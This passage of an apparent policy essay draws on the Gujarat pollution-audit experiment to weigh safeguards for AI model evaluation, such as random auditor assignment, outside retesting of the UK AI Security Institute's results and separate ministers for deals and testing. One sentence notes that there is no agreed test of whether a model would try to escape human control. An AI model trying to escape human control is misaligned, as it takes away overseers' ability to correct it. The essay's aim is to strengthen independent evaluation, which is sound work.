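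Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly audit by a private firm, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported too much pollution could expect to lose the client. Duflo and colleagues checked the auditors' readings against their own. According to their research summary, the auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

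The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. Roughly half kept the old system, and the others got a new one with several changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants couldn't choose a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Other technicians repeated some of the readings, without warning the auditor.
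- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from choosing more honest auditors. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall compared with the differences between plants. The heaviest polluters cut the most. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show exactly how much each one contributed.

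The researchers promoted the findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state.

### Which parts would work for AI

Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. If the developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies usually do with financial audits, Illinois will recreate the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The developers could instead pay into a fund that a public body uses to hire the auditors.

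Random assignment is the hardest part to copy. Gujarat had many audit firms, while only a few organisations can test a frontier model well, and some of them also work for the labs. Random assignment among three candidates would still be better than letting the lab choose, as long as all three were competent. Britain could also increase the number of capable testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help set requirements for private testing firms in sensitive areas, and the national accreditation service could then certify those firms. This would need a political decision to widen AISI's mandate. It would also make AISI responsible for helping British testing firms grow, giving it a small dual mandate of its own, a drawback that Cavanaugh and Camilleri don't discuss.

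For AISI, the most useful safeguard seems to be having an outside evaluator repeat some of its tests. Suppose the evaluator retests a random fifth of the models AISI has examined and detects 90% of serious flaws. Each suppressed flaw then has an 18% chance of coming to light, and an official who hid ten would have an 86% chance of being exposed. AISI would find so few serious flaws that it could take years to hide ten, but even an 18% risk might deter a minister whose career would end if the suppression were discovered. The outside evaluator would have to be free to publish its results, or the same minister could silence it as well as AISI.

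The retests would work better for some dangers than others. A second evaluator can check a hacking result by rerunning the test. But there is no agreed measure of whether a model would try to escape human control, so two honest evaluators might disagree. Readers would at least learn from their disagreement that the verdict depended on judgement.

A foreign institute could do the rechecking, and it might have less interest in a British data centre, just as federal bank examiners had less interest in a state's jobs. The American evaluator's dual mandate counts against it, though it is the obvious candidate. Canada's or Japan's institute might be a better choice for American models, if the labs and the US government agreed to share them. Every additional evaluator also increases the risk that a model's secrets will leak.

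Gujarat's plants couldn't refuse an audit, and the regulator could punish them for polluting. Better audit reports therefore had consequences, which probably explains why pollution fell. Even if AISI copied the whole audit design, a lab could still release its model unchanged.

### What distance would cost

The main objection to these safeguards is that AISI is useful because it is close to the labs and to ministers. The labs show it unreleased models, the prime minister reads its letters, and the intelligence agencies share secret information with it. An institute that kept its distance might be impartial but know very little.

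The objection combines distance from ministers with distance from the labs. Access to models depends mainly on the labs and the American government, and a tester doesn't have to be part of the British government to get it. METR, a private organisation, got internal data from Anthropic, for example. Influence over policy and access to secrets both depend on ministers. Independence from ministers therefore puts a tester's influence at risk more than its access to models, while powers over the labs mainly put that access at risk.

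| Safeguard | Needs a new law? | Risk to access | Risk to expertise | Risk to influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right to test | Yes | Labs may delay British releases | Little | Little |
| Separate regulator | Yes | Labs may be less candid | Splits a small group of experts | Little |
| Protected budget and director | For full protection | Intelligence agencies may share less | Little | Less contact with ministers |
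| Separate ministers for deals and testing | No | Little | None | Little |
| Public list of tests | No | Small, if AISI waits until release | None | None |
| Waiting period for all testers | Probably not | None | Harder to recruit | None |
| Disclosure of job talks | No | None | Little | None |
| Random retests by outsiders | Not if labs agree | Labs must admit a second tester | Competes for the same people | Little |

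Separate ministers, a list of tests and disclosure of job talks have almost none of these drawbacks. Reynolds's objection does not apply to them, because none would force a lab to do anything. They also target the conflict of interest most directly, whereas a legal right to test mainly remedies dependence on the labs.

A list of tests would show that AISI had withheld a result but not why, and a lab could still refuse to provide its next model. Ministers may also resist these safeguards because interference would become easier to notice. But Burnham could move the growth zones out of Narayan's brief without asking Parliament, the labs or Washington.
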